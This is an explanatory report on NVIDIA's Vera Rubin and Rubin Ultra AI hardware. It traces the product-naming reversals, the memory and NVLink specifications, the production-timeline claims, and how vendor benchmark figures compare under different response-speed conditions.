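# NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and Rubin Ultra AI systems, 2024 to 2027

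## What NVIDIA announced in 2024 and 2025, and how to read the product names

Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's generation of data-center hardware for artificial intelligence after Blackwell, which it introduced in March 2024. It is named after the astronomer whose work established the presence of dark matter. The name covers a graphics processing unit (GPU) called Rubin, a central processing unit (CPU) called Vera, and the liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A faster version, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. NVIDIA published the plan in pieces, during which it changed how it counts GPUs and then changed back. As a result, one rack has had two names, and two different machines have shared a name.

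### What the hardware does

A CPU works through instructions largely one after another, which suits operating systems and control logic. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work on many numbers at once. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, drew this contrast in a June 2024 speech, which Chiang transcribed in *Think in Context*. Huang gave the linear algebra of deep learning as an example of work that suits the GPU. An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running the model means multiplying those weights by numbers that represent the input.

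In training, GPUs repeatedly run enormous amounts of text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers users. Inference has two steps. The model first analyzes its input, then generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Rubin CPX graphics card for disaggregated AI inference* (2025).

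These steps strain different parts of the chip. All the tokens of a prompt are available at the start, so the GPU can apply each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of them, and arithmetic speed sets the limit. When the model writes its answer, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to fetch the weights again for each token. It does little arithmetic with each weight, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory into the processor. This is why NVIDIA mounts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), vertical stacks of memory chips, right beside the processor.

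Memory bandwidth limits how quickly a GPU can generate tokens for one user. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU before Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Reading all of that memory once takes 36 milliseconds. If a model's weights filled the memory and every token needed all of them, one user could get at most about 28 tokens per second, however fast the GPU did the arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each read but does not make it faster. Huang said in his March 2026 keynote that a chip has limited surface area for both the arithmetic that high throughput needs and the bandwidth that quick responses need (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026).

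Arithmetic speed means little without the number format, which sets how many bits store each number. FP8 uses eight, FP4 uses four, and NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own four-bit format. Halving the bits roughly doubles the number of weights that fit in memory and lets the chip do more operations per second, but it makes each number less precise. NVIDIA also often quotes speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Patel and colleagues point out that this doubles the quoted speed of the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 GPU, from about 989 to 1,979 teraflops in a 16-bit format, and that nobody uses the feature. They treat the FP4 figures for Rubin as dense, meaning without sparsity.

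A die is one piece of silicon. Chip-making equipment can print only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit, so NVIDIA makes a bigger processor by placing two dies of about that size side by side in one package. A Rubin package has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, as TechSpot reported when NVIDIA showed the board. Blackwell also has two dies per package.

Large models need many packages. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) describes the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of a Blackwell rack as functioning as a unit, joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest connection. The GPUs that NVLink joins form an NVLink domain. Its size matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens constantly cross between GPUs. In an August talk on NVLink, NVIDIA (2025) listed domain size,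 high bandwidth and low latency among the requirements for a rack-scale machine. Traffic that leaves the domain has to use the ordinary data-center network, which is much slower. NVIDIA's 2025 figures for the Vera Rubin rack were 260 TB/s over NVLink and 28.8 TB/s through the network cards, about one-ninth as much.

Distance limits the size of a domain. Copper links are cheap, reliable and efficient, but Huang put their useful reach at "a meter or two" in his March 2025 keynote (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). A larger domain therefore needs either a denser rack or optical links between racks, and NVIDIA has since announced both.

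### Computex 2024: names and a yearly rhythm

Huang first named Rubin on June 2, 2024, just before the Computex trade show in Taipei, when customers were still waiting for the first Blackwell GPUs. According to King and Savov (2024) in Bloomberg, he said NVIDIA would upgrade its AI accelerators every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026.

Huang disclosed mostly names. NVIDIA's own account, Caulfield's *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, lists new GPUs, an Arm-based CPU called Vera, a sixth generation of NVLink, a network card called CX9 and a switch called X1600, but gives no figure for the GPU's arithmetic speed, memory capacity or memory bandwidth. Huang's roadmap slide added a speed of 3,600 gigabytes per second for NVLink 6 and the labels "8S HBM4" for Rubin in 2026 and "12S HBM4" for Rubin Ultra in 2027, which AEI (2024) reproduced. Tom's Hardware's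 *Nvidia Rubin revealed as Blackwell successor, powerful Vera CPU coming too* (2024) called the details "thin on the ground" and took "8S" to mean stacks eight layers high. Mobile Europe's *Nvidia unveils new data centre GPU architecture called Rubin* (2024) read it as eight stacks, the number in the finished package, and noted that NVIDIA had held back the key specifications of the combined Vera Rubin board.

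The NVLink speed NVIDIA originally announced for Rubin, 3.6 TB/s per GPU, has not changed. NVIDIA increased the number of memory stacks in Rubin Ultra from 12 to 16 within nine months. It initially gave only the year 2026 for Rubin, which Tom's Hardware took to mean early 2026, but later specified the second half.

Huang told the March 2025 audience that NVIDIA updates its architecture every year and starts a new product line every two, and that it tries to take its risks with chips, networking and racks separately. A yearly release is therefore not always a wholly new machine. Vera Rubin has new chips but keeps Oberon, the 72-package rack design that Blackwell already used. "Basically everything is brand new except for the chassis," Huang said, as quoted in NVIDIA's live blog, *GTC 2025* (2025). NVIDIA planned to introduce a new rack, Kyber, with Rubin Ultra a year later.

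### GTC 2025: the first specification

NVIDIA gave the first real specifications for Vera Rubin on March 18, 2025, at GTC, its annual developer conference in San Jose. The rack was then called Vera Rubin NVL144 and was due in the second half of 2026. In its keynote slides, NVIDIA (2025) put it at 3.6 exaflops for inference in FP4 and 1.2 exaflops for training in FP8, with 75 terabytes of "fast memory". NVIDIA said it would be 3.3 times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra rack. Each of the rack's 72 Rubin packages would hold 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the new generation of stacked memory, and deliver 50 petaflops in FP4, which adds up to the rack's 3.6 exaflops.

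"Fast memory" is a generous label, because only 20.7 terabytes of it is HBM4 (72 packages of 288 gigabytes each). The other 54 terabytes are conventional, far slower memory attached to the Vera CPUs, as NVIDIA's later datasheet for the rack makes clear.

The slide also gave 13 TB/s of HBM4 bandwidth, without stating whether this was per package or per rack. It must be per package, because NVIDIA marked it as a 1.6-fold gain, which matches Blackwell Ultra's 8 TB/s per package, and a whole Blackwell rack already reached 576 TB/s. Patel and colleagues printed 20.5 TB/s, but their own inputs support NVIDIA's figure, since eight stacks, each with 2,048 data lines running at 6.4 gigabits per second, give 13.1 TB/s. NVIDIA (2026) raised the bandwidth to 22 TB/s at the CES trade show the following January but left the 3.6 exaflops unchanged.

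Rubin Ultra was to follow in the second half of 2027, with 15 exaflops in FP4 for a full Kyber rack. A generation called Feynman was to come in 2028, though the roadmap specified little about it beyond "next-generation HBM". Huang said he showed products so far ahead because customers have to arrange land, power and capital two or three years before the machines arrive, and he wanted to plan with them "so that we don't surprise you in May". Patel and colleagues thought NVIDIA unveiled Kyber early for the same reason, since the rack needs changes to the data center around it.

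In slides for financial analysts at the same conference, however, NVIDIA (2025) stated that it would offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis" and that nobody should read the roadmap as a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Technology companies routinely publish such disclaimers, so this one is no sign that NVIDIA doubted its dates. Still, customers were planning buildings around a schedule that NVIDIA remained free to change.

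On November 19, 2025, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had "visibility" to half a trillion dollars of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). "Visibility" is a weaker term than "orders", and the total included revenue that NVIDIA had already booked, since most of 2025 was over. The total averages $62.5 billion a quarter, compared with the $51 billion of data-center revenue that Kress reported for the latest quarter. She did not split it between the two generations, but most of it was presumably for Blackwell, because she also said that Rubin would ramp up only in the second half of 2026. In March 2026 NVIDIA replaced this outlook with one of at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC 2026 Keynote summary* (2026).

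### Why one rack has two names

The "NVL" in a product name stands for NVLink, and the number after it is the number of GPUs that NVLink connects, but NVIDIA has changed what it counts as a GPU. For Blackwell, it counted packages, so a rack with 72 packages was an NVL72. In March 2025 Huang said this had been a mistake because a Blackwell package is really two GPUs, and calling it one "screws up" the naming of the links. From Rubin onward, NVIDIA would count each die as a GPU, so Vera Rubin, with the same 72 packages as Blackwell, became NVL144. Patel and colleagues predicted that the change would be "annoying for everyone to understand".

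Growth in GPU purchases can look different depending on whether dies or packages are counted. In the same keynote, Huang compared the 1.3 million Hopper GPUs that the four largest American cloud companies bought in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs so far in 2025. Those 3.6 million were dies, in 1.8 million packages, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025). Purchases had therefore grown 2.8-fold by die and about 1.4-fold by package. Counting dies is defensible here because a Hopper GPU has only one, but a reader who missed the change in unit would think that purchases of packages had grown 2.8-fold.

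NVIDIA kept to the new count for the rest of 2025. In September, NVIDIA (2025) announced a "Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX", a variant with an extra chip for processing long prompts. A later company statement, quoted by Zuhair in *NVIDIA Unveils Development On ‘Kyber’ Rack-Scale Generation*, still described Kyber as housing 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. At CES in January 2026, however, NVIDIA called the rack Vera Rubin NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, explained in a briefing that "we're just being consistent with how we've deployed and talked about it for Blackwell." CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which reported his remark, confirms that NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages. The 2026 rack has the same 75 terabytes of fast memory and 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth that NVIDIA had announced for the NVL144.

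Rubin Ultra went through the same reversal in naming. In both 2025 and March 2026, NVIDIA presented its package as having four compute dies instead of two. The 2025 name, NVL576, counted the dies in the 144 packages of one Kyber rack. In March 2026 Huang described Kyber as joining 144 GPUs, and the rack became Kyber NVL144. Its speed was still 15 exaflops, The Decoder reported. NVIDIA then reused the name NVL576 in 2026 for a group of Oberon racks, each with 72 packages, that optical links join into one domain. Huang did not give the number of racks, but 576 packages at 72 per rack would make eight racks.

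| Name | When NVIDIA used it | Machine | Multiplication | Unit in the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | One Oberon rack | 72 packages × 2 dies = 144 | Dies |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | From January 2026 | The same Oberon rack | 1 rack × 72 packages = 72 | Packages |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | One Kyber rack | 144 packages × 4 dies = 576 | Dies |
| Kyber NVL144 | From March 2026 | One Kyber rack | 1 rack × 144 packages = 144 | Packages |
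| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | From March 2026 | Eight Oberon racks with optical links | 8 racks × 72 packages = 576 | Packages |

The names "NVL144" and "NVL576" each refer to two different products, which are easy to confuse. The 2026 NVL144 has twice as many packages as the 2025 NVL144 and roughly four times the FP4 speed. The old NVL576's 15 exaflops figure does not apply to the new one, whose 576 packages would reach 57.6 exaflops at 100 petaflops per package, the March 2026 figure for Rubin Ultra.

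Speeds for a whole rack are safe to compare across the change of names because they do not depend on how NVIDIA counts GPUs, but speeds per GPU are not safe to compare. The 50 petaflops quoted for a Rubin GPU is the speed of a whole package. Dividing the rack's 3.6 exaflops by the 144 in its old name gives 25 petaflops, which is the speed of half a Rubin GPU.

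## The Vera Rubin NVL72 as specified in 2026: chips, rack and performance claims

NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026 as six chips designed together, and added a seventh in March. Most of the specification matched the previous year's plan. The big exception was memory bandwidth. NVIDIA raised it sharply in September 2025 and a little further in January, but had partly lowered it by late November.

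### The chips and what they do

The Rubin GPU does most of the arithmetic. Its two dies hold 336 billion transistors, about 62 percent more than Blackwell Ultra, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Its speed depends heavily on the number format. In late November 2026 NVIDIA's product page listed 50 petaflops in NVFP4 for inference, 35 petaflops in NVFP4 for training, 17.5 in FP8 and 4 in the 16-bit format BF16. The BF16 figure is only about four times the dense 16-bit speed of the 2022 H100.

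NVIDIA marks the 50 petaflops as sparse and the 35 petaflops as dense, whereas SemiAnalysis had treated the 50 as a dense figure in 2025. On earlier GPUs, developers had to prune a model's weights and retrain it before they could use sparsity, so nobody did. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin can apply sparsity to activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs. The chip keeps two values in every group of four, sets the others to zero and skips them. This needs no retraining, but it can discard half of the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. As of July, NVIDIA had published no data on how this affects accuracy, and 35 petaflops is the safer figure for most purposes.

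Each Vera CPU has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of conventional memory, and connects to two Rubin GPUs over a 1.8 TB/s link. The CPU also runs the tools that an AI agent calls, such as a compiler or a database query, while the GPUs run the model. Vera was 1.8 times as fast as a 128-core AMD server chip on a set of agent workloads, according to NVIDIA figures reported in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* (Burke, 2026).

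The other four chips move data. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens pass between GPUs through the NVLink 6 switches, which also do some of the arithmetic needed to combine results from several GPUs. Traffic to other racks leaves through ConnectX-9 network cards, and Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches carry it across the data center. BlueField-4 handles storage and security. It keeps cloud customers' work separate and manages flash storage for the KV cache, the keys and values that a model has already computed for earlier tokens. The GPUs can fetch a long conversation's cache from this storage instead of processing the whole conversation again. NVIDIA claims this storage allows up to five times higher inference throughput, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

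### The rack, its power and its cooling

At 50 petaflops each, the rack's 72 packages provide the 3.6 exaflops that NVIDIA announced in 2025, but at the dense rate of 35 petaflops each they provide only 2.52 exaflops. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to the CPUs, also as announced.

NVIDIA's specification table does not list rack power, but the company's other figures allow an estimate. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else in the data center, or 180 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack. In a November benchmark, NVIDIA reported 100.9 kilowatts for 32 Rubin GPUs, which would be 227 kilowatts for 72. The GPUs account for most of this power. According to Tom's Hardware, KeyBanc analysts reported that NVIDIA had raised the power limit of a Rubin GPU from 1.8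 to 2.3 kilowatts to stay ahead of AMD's competing MI455X. At that limit, 72 GPUs alone would draw 166 kilowatts. That would leave only about 14 of the 180 kilowatts for CPUs, switches and cooling, so NVIDIA's 100-megawatt plan probably assumes that the GPUs do not all run at their limit at once.

The rack is liquid-cooled, and the liquid can enter at up to 45°C. A data center designed for that temperature can do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool the water in most facilities. Ibarra and colleagues still assumed the same cooling overhead for Vera Rubin as for Blackwell, because most operators build for a mix of machines.

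The rack's trays also have no internal cables. NVIDIA (2026) said at CES that this makes assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster than with Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues expected production to ramp up much faster, both because of this change and because NVIDIA had put a great deal of effort into fixing the copper backplane that connects the GPUs in the Blackwell rack.

### Which figures rose and which did not

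| Per GPU package | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin, March 2025 | Rubin, January 2026 | Rubin, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 13 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVFP4 speed for inference | about 15 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 50 petaflops (sparse) |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

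NVIDIA asked memory makers for HBM4 that runs well above the industry-standard speed so that it could catch up with AMD's next accelerator, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that NVIDIA had confirmed an increase in memory bandwidth from 13 to 20.5 TB/s, and in January 2026 the figure rose to 22 TB/s. The suppliers struggled, and SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s. NVIDIA's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives 19.6 TB/s for AMD's MI455X, so NVIDIA seems to be slightly behind AMD on this measure despite having changed its specification.

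It is still a large improvement over Blackwell Ultra. Reading all 288 gigabytes of memory once takes 15 milliseconds instead of 36. For a model that fills the memory, this raises the maximum speed for one user from about 28 tokens per second to about 67.

The lower NVLink figure is harder to explain. NVIDIA had quoted 3.6 TB/s per GPU since 2024, but the product page now lists 3 TB/s, and 216 TB/s for the rack instead of 260. An October post by vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, also implies about 3 TB/s per GPU. The post, which NVIDIA employees helped write, puts Rubin's NVLink bandwidth at 1.7 times Blackwell's. But in a November 16 technical post about training, NVIDIA (2026) still gave 3.6 TB/s.

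The rack's specified arithmetic speed has barely changed since the 2025 announcement. Its FP8 figure rose from 1.2 to 1.26 exaflops, and its headline NVFP4 figure stayed at 3.6 exaflops. The NVFP4 figure is 3.3 times Blackwell Ultra's, but this compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell Ultra's dense speed. In dense speed, Rubin's 35 petaflops per GPU is about 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's 15.

Rubin has the same memory capacity per GPU as Blackwell Ultra. Ibarra and colleagues say that 32-bit arithmetic is no faster, and they think the delay before a memory read begins probably hasn't shrunk. They describe Rubin as a "Blackwell kicker", an extension of the older design. This helps customers because low-level programs written for Blackwell run on Rubin. Engineers had to rewrite programs written for Hopper, the previous generation, to run them on Blackwell.

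### Prefill, decode and the hardware for each

Inference has two steps, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the GPU processes the prompt and fills the KV cache, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the GPU reads the cache and the weights for every token it writes, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A GPU that does both steps always leaves either its arithmetic units or its memory bandwidth underused, and both are expensive. Operators can reduce this waste by running the two steps on separate groups of GPUs, which NVIDIA's Dynamo software manages, but all of those GPUs still have the same expensive memory.

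In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip for prefill. It had one die and 128 GB of GDDR7, the kind of memory found on gaming graphics cards. GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, according to SemiAnalysis. The chip's bandwidth would have been about 2 TB/s, a tenth of the standard Rubin's, but it would have lost very little performance on prefill, which needs little bandwidth for the amount of arithmetic it does.

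At GTC in March 2026, NVIDIA introduced the Groq 3 LPX, a separate rack for decode. Its chips are based on the designs of Groq, a company that specialized in fast inference. Groq's chips hold weights in memory on the processor, which is very fast but small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. NVIDIA says Rubin GPUs process long contexts and also decode, while the LPX takes over where users want extremely quick responses. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when a customer pairs the LPX with a Rubin rack. The projection covers several price tiers, and for the most expensive ones NVIDIA assumes a 2-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens in its cache.

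CPX seems to have been dropped from this generation, judging by its absence from NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA added the LPX as the platform's seventh chip on March 16, and in late November the page listed seven chips and five kinds of rack: the NVL72, the LPX, one for Vera CPUs, one for BlueField-4 storage and one for Ethernet switches. NVIDIA may still use the idea behind CPX in a later product.

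The growth of AI agents may help explain the shift. An agent resends its whole history to the model with every step, so most of each prompt is text the model has already processed. In AgentX, a benchmark of coding agents that SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026, more than 95 percent of prompt tokens can come from the KV cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). That leaves less work for a chip that only does prefill. The caches are large, though. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in another set of agent sessions, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

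Rubin also supports a new format that makes decode more efficient by storing each weight in about three bits. The chip keeps a table of eight values for every block of 512 weights, and each weight is a 3-bit pointer into that table. Ibarra and colleagues calculated the memory needed for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format and need six Rubin packages, while in the new format they take up 1,094 gigabytes and need four. How much accuracy the model would lose depends on how well developers choose the eight values.

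### Testing the inference claims

At CES, NVIDIA claimed that Vera Rubin would cut the cost of inference per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's and train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs. The company also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt.

Both inference claims compare Rubin with the GB200 NVL72, the original Blackwell rack, on the Kimi-K2-Thinking model with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. NVIDIA does not give a number format or response speed in its footnotes, although it describes the work as "highly interactive" in the text. The baseline favors Rubin, since the newer Blackwell Ultra was already on sale in the GB300 NVL72 rack.

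CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's hardware, published the first measurement by a customer in July 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 in NVFP4 on a Vera Rubin rack and a GB200 rack, and found that the Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt at the same response speed. Ibarra and colleagues identified this speed as about 150 tokens per second for each user. They also noticed that CoreWeave's GB200 results were from 2025, when the software for that rack was new.

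Most of the tenfold gain disappears when Blackwell runs its July 2026 software. Vera Rubin then produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. At 300 it produced 5.4 times as many, but only because the GB300 could barely run that fast. A customer choosing between the two racks in 2026 would get Blackwell with its current software, even if CoreWeave's comparison was arguably fairer because Rubin's software was also new and should improve.

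Cost is a harder test than power because a Rubin GPU is more expensive to own. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 GPU and $1.84 for a GB200 GPU. To reach one-tenth of the GB200's cost per token, each Rubin GPU would have to produce about 19 times as many tokens. In their analysis, Rubin came closest at 150 tokens per second, where it was nearly eight times cheaper per token than GB200 running the 2025 software. Compared with GB200 running current software, Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper at up to 100 tokens per second and three times cheaper at 200.

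MLPerf offers a stricter comparison. It is a set of benchmarks with common rules, in which companies run the tests themselves and review one another's submissions. NVIDIA entered Vera Rubin in the September 2026 inference round as a preview system. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the throughput of each system, and dividing by the number of GPUs gives these ratios:

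| Model | Limit on response time | Vera Rubin throughput per GPU relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 milliseconds per token | 2.3× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 milliseconds per token | 2.5× |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | None | 1.8× |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 12 seconds per query | 1.9× |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.5 seconds per query | 3.7× |

The 3.7 in the last row is the figure NVIDIA advertises. These ratios are per GPU, and a Rubin GPU uses more power than a Blackwell Ultra GPU, so the gains per megawatt would be smaller.

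Vera Rubin's lead over Blackwell grows as the limit on response time gets tighter, as it also does in CoreWeave's data. To respond faster, a system has to serve fewer users at once, so it shares each read of the weights among fewer tokens. A rack's total output collapses as it approaches its maximum response speed, which is higher for Rubin than for Blackwell. If NVIDIA picks a speed near Blackwell's maximum but well below Rubin's, the ratio of Rubin's output to Blackwell's can be many times larger than any difference in the hardware.

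This probably explains much of the largest figure NVIDIA has published. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, August 2026) reported that Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack and cut token costs 35-fold. NVIDIA measured this itself, running DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user on AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. It published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. In October vLLM reported 7.8 times the throughput per GPU on the same benchmark, even though its baseline was the older GB200.

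In November, Vera Rubin did deliver more than ten times the tokens per second per kilowatt of a GB300 rack, at a more ordinary speed. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compared the two on Kimi K3 with a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The test was MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of agent workloads, and the Rubin result was still provisional. Thirty-two Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.9 kilowatts, or 410 per kilowatt. The 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, or 37 per kilowatt, which makes the ratio 11.

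However, the two systems had very different loads. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once, or 32 per GPU, while the GB300 system handled 48, or one per GPU. The GB300 system also ran somewhat faster than the required minimum, at 56 tokens per second, so a run closer to that minimum might have narrowed the gap. Across all three models in the benchmark, NVIDIA reported gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt.

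Tenfold gains per megawatt are therefore real for large models under some conditions. An operator serving many users at moderate speed should expect a gain closer to twofold, at least on models like DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA, its customers or its partners produced all of these measurements, including those SemiAnalysis reanalyzed.

### Testing the training claim

NVIDIA's claim that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs for training as GB200 is a projection. It compares how many of each GPU a customer would need to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. For the claim to hold, each Rubin GPU would have to do four times the work of a GB200 GPU.

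The November round of MLPerf Training showed smaller gains, though against the newer GB300. NVIDIA reported between 1.4 and 2 times the performance per GPU on seven benchmarks. The best result was on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It took 1,024 Rubin GPUs 4.14 minutes to train the model to the target accuracy, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300 GPUs. That 1.94-fold speedup is not far below the 2.3-fold difference in dense NVFP4 speed.

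GB300 racks trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks in an earlier round, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. If both best gains applied to the same model, Rubin would be about 3.1 times as fast as GB200, and a customer would need roughly a third as many GPUs. The model in NVIDIA's projection is 15 times the size of DeepSeek-V3, and Rubin's faster links and memory might help more at that size. A fourfold gain is possible for that model, but the MLPerf results do not demonstrate it.

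## From "full production" in January 2026 to the first revenue

Jensen Huang said on January 5, 2026 that Vera Rubin was in "full production". NVIDIA shipped the first racks that earned it revenue seven months later, in August. The January statement could still be true, because "production" can mean several steps that are months apart. But anyone who took it to mean that customers were about to receive racks was misled.

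### What "production" can mean

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's processors, first makes a small test batch of a new chip, and NVIDIA's engineers check that the chips work. TSMC then mass-produces wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into dies. A wafer for an advanced chip spends months in the factory, and packaging the dies with their memory takes more time. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packages into racks, then test and deliver the racks. Finally, the customer connects a rack to power, cooling and the network, runs its own tests, and accepts it for use.

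NVIDIA can therefore be "in production" before it has anything to deliver. It can also report revenue before a rack is in use, because some of its buyers are server makers, which still have to build and deliver the racks.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or event | Furthest stage the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Rubin is "in full production" | Working chips back from the factory |
| Late February | NVIDIA sends customers the first samples | Samples with customers |
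| March | Huang repeats the production claim | Samples with customers |
| May 31 | Vera Rubin is "ramping into full production" | Volume production of components, and server makers building systems |
| July | CoreWeave publishes measurements from a Vera Rubin rack | An early rack running at a customer |
| August | NVIDIA ships the first racks for revenue | Delivery of production racks |
| November 17 | NVIDIA reports that the rack "has shipped" | Racks in service at several cloud companies |

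### The claim from January to May

NVIDIA's summary of the CES speech used the phrase "now in full production", but Huang gave more modest details. All six chips were back from the manufacturers, and customers would deploy them in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). This was progress, because a delay to any one chip could have held up the platform. These details show that NVIDIA had working chips, but not that TSMC was making them in volume.

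Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule* took NVIDIA's claim of "full production" literally. ServeTheHome (2026) instead called it an "everything remains on schedule" announcement, noting that NVIDIA was not yet shipping the hardware and would not start ramping up production until the second half of the year.

ServeTheHome was closer to the truth, because NVIDIA had planned all along to ramp up in the second half of 2026. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* describes the same plan and reports that NVIDIA had received its first silicon. In January, the company still said partners would sell Rubin products in the second half, so customers would not get them any earlier.

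Huang repeated the "full production" claim at GTC in March. By then, customers had their first samples, which let a cloud company test its software and prepare its data centers but are weak evidence of production volume. When NVIDIA returned to the subject on May 31, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) added "again" to its headline and listed the two earlier announcements.

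The May wording was weaker than January's because it described the platform as ramping into full production, not already in it. But NVIDIA (2026) now gave more detail, citing more than 350 factories in 30 countries and production shipments due to start in the fall. It also listed 29 companies as "in full-scale production of Vera Rubin". Some of them, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build servers. Others, such as MinIO and WEKA, are known for storage software and do not manufacture racks, so for them the phrase can only mean that their products are ready to work with the platform.

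*Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, published by Tom's Hardware in late August, dates the ramp-up of components, including the Rubin GPU and Vera CPU, to the spring. This is the best evidence for when volume production began, and it fits the time it takes to turn wafers into racks. A spring start is later than NVIDIA's January claim suggested but earlier than ServeTheHome expected.

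### Reports of a delay, and Huang's denial

In June and July there were reports that manufacturing problems could delay Vera Rubin. Companies that supply parts for NVIDIA's servers disagreed. They expected to finish the product transition in the second quarter and to see business pick up from the third, according to *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. These suppliers know their own orders, but they have an interest in sounding confident.

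At a developer event in Tokyo on July 15, Huang told reporters that reports of a delay were "not true", according to Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay, continuing Nvidia's running rebuttal*. He also promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang did not address a separate rumor about the Kyber rack planned for Rubin Ultra.

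Huang was mostly right. On July 21, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* that the first systems were powering on, and CoreWeave published its measurements the same month. CoreWeave's rack was running before NVIDIA shipped any for revenue, so it was presumably an early test unit. NVIDIA made the first paid shipments in August, slightly ahead of the fall date it had given in May.

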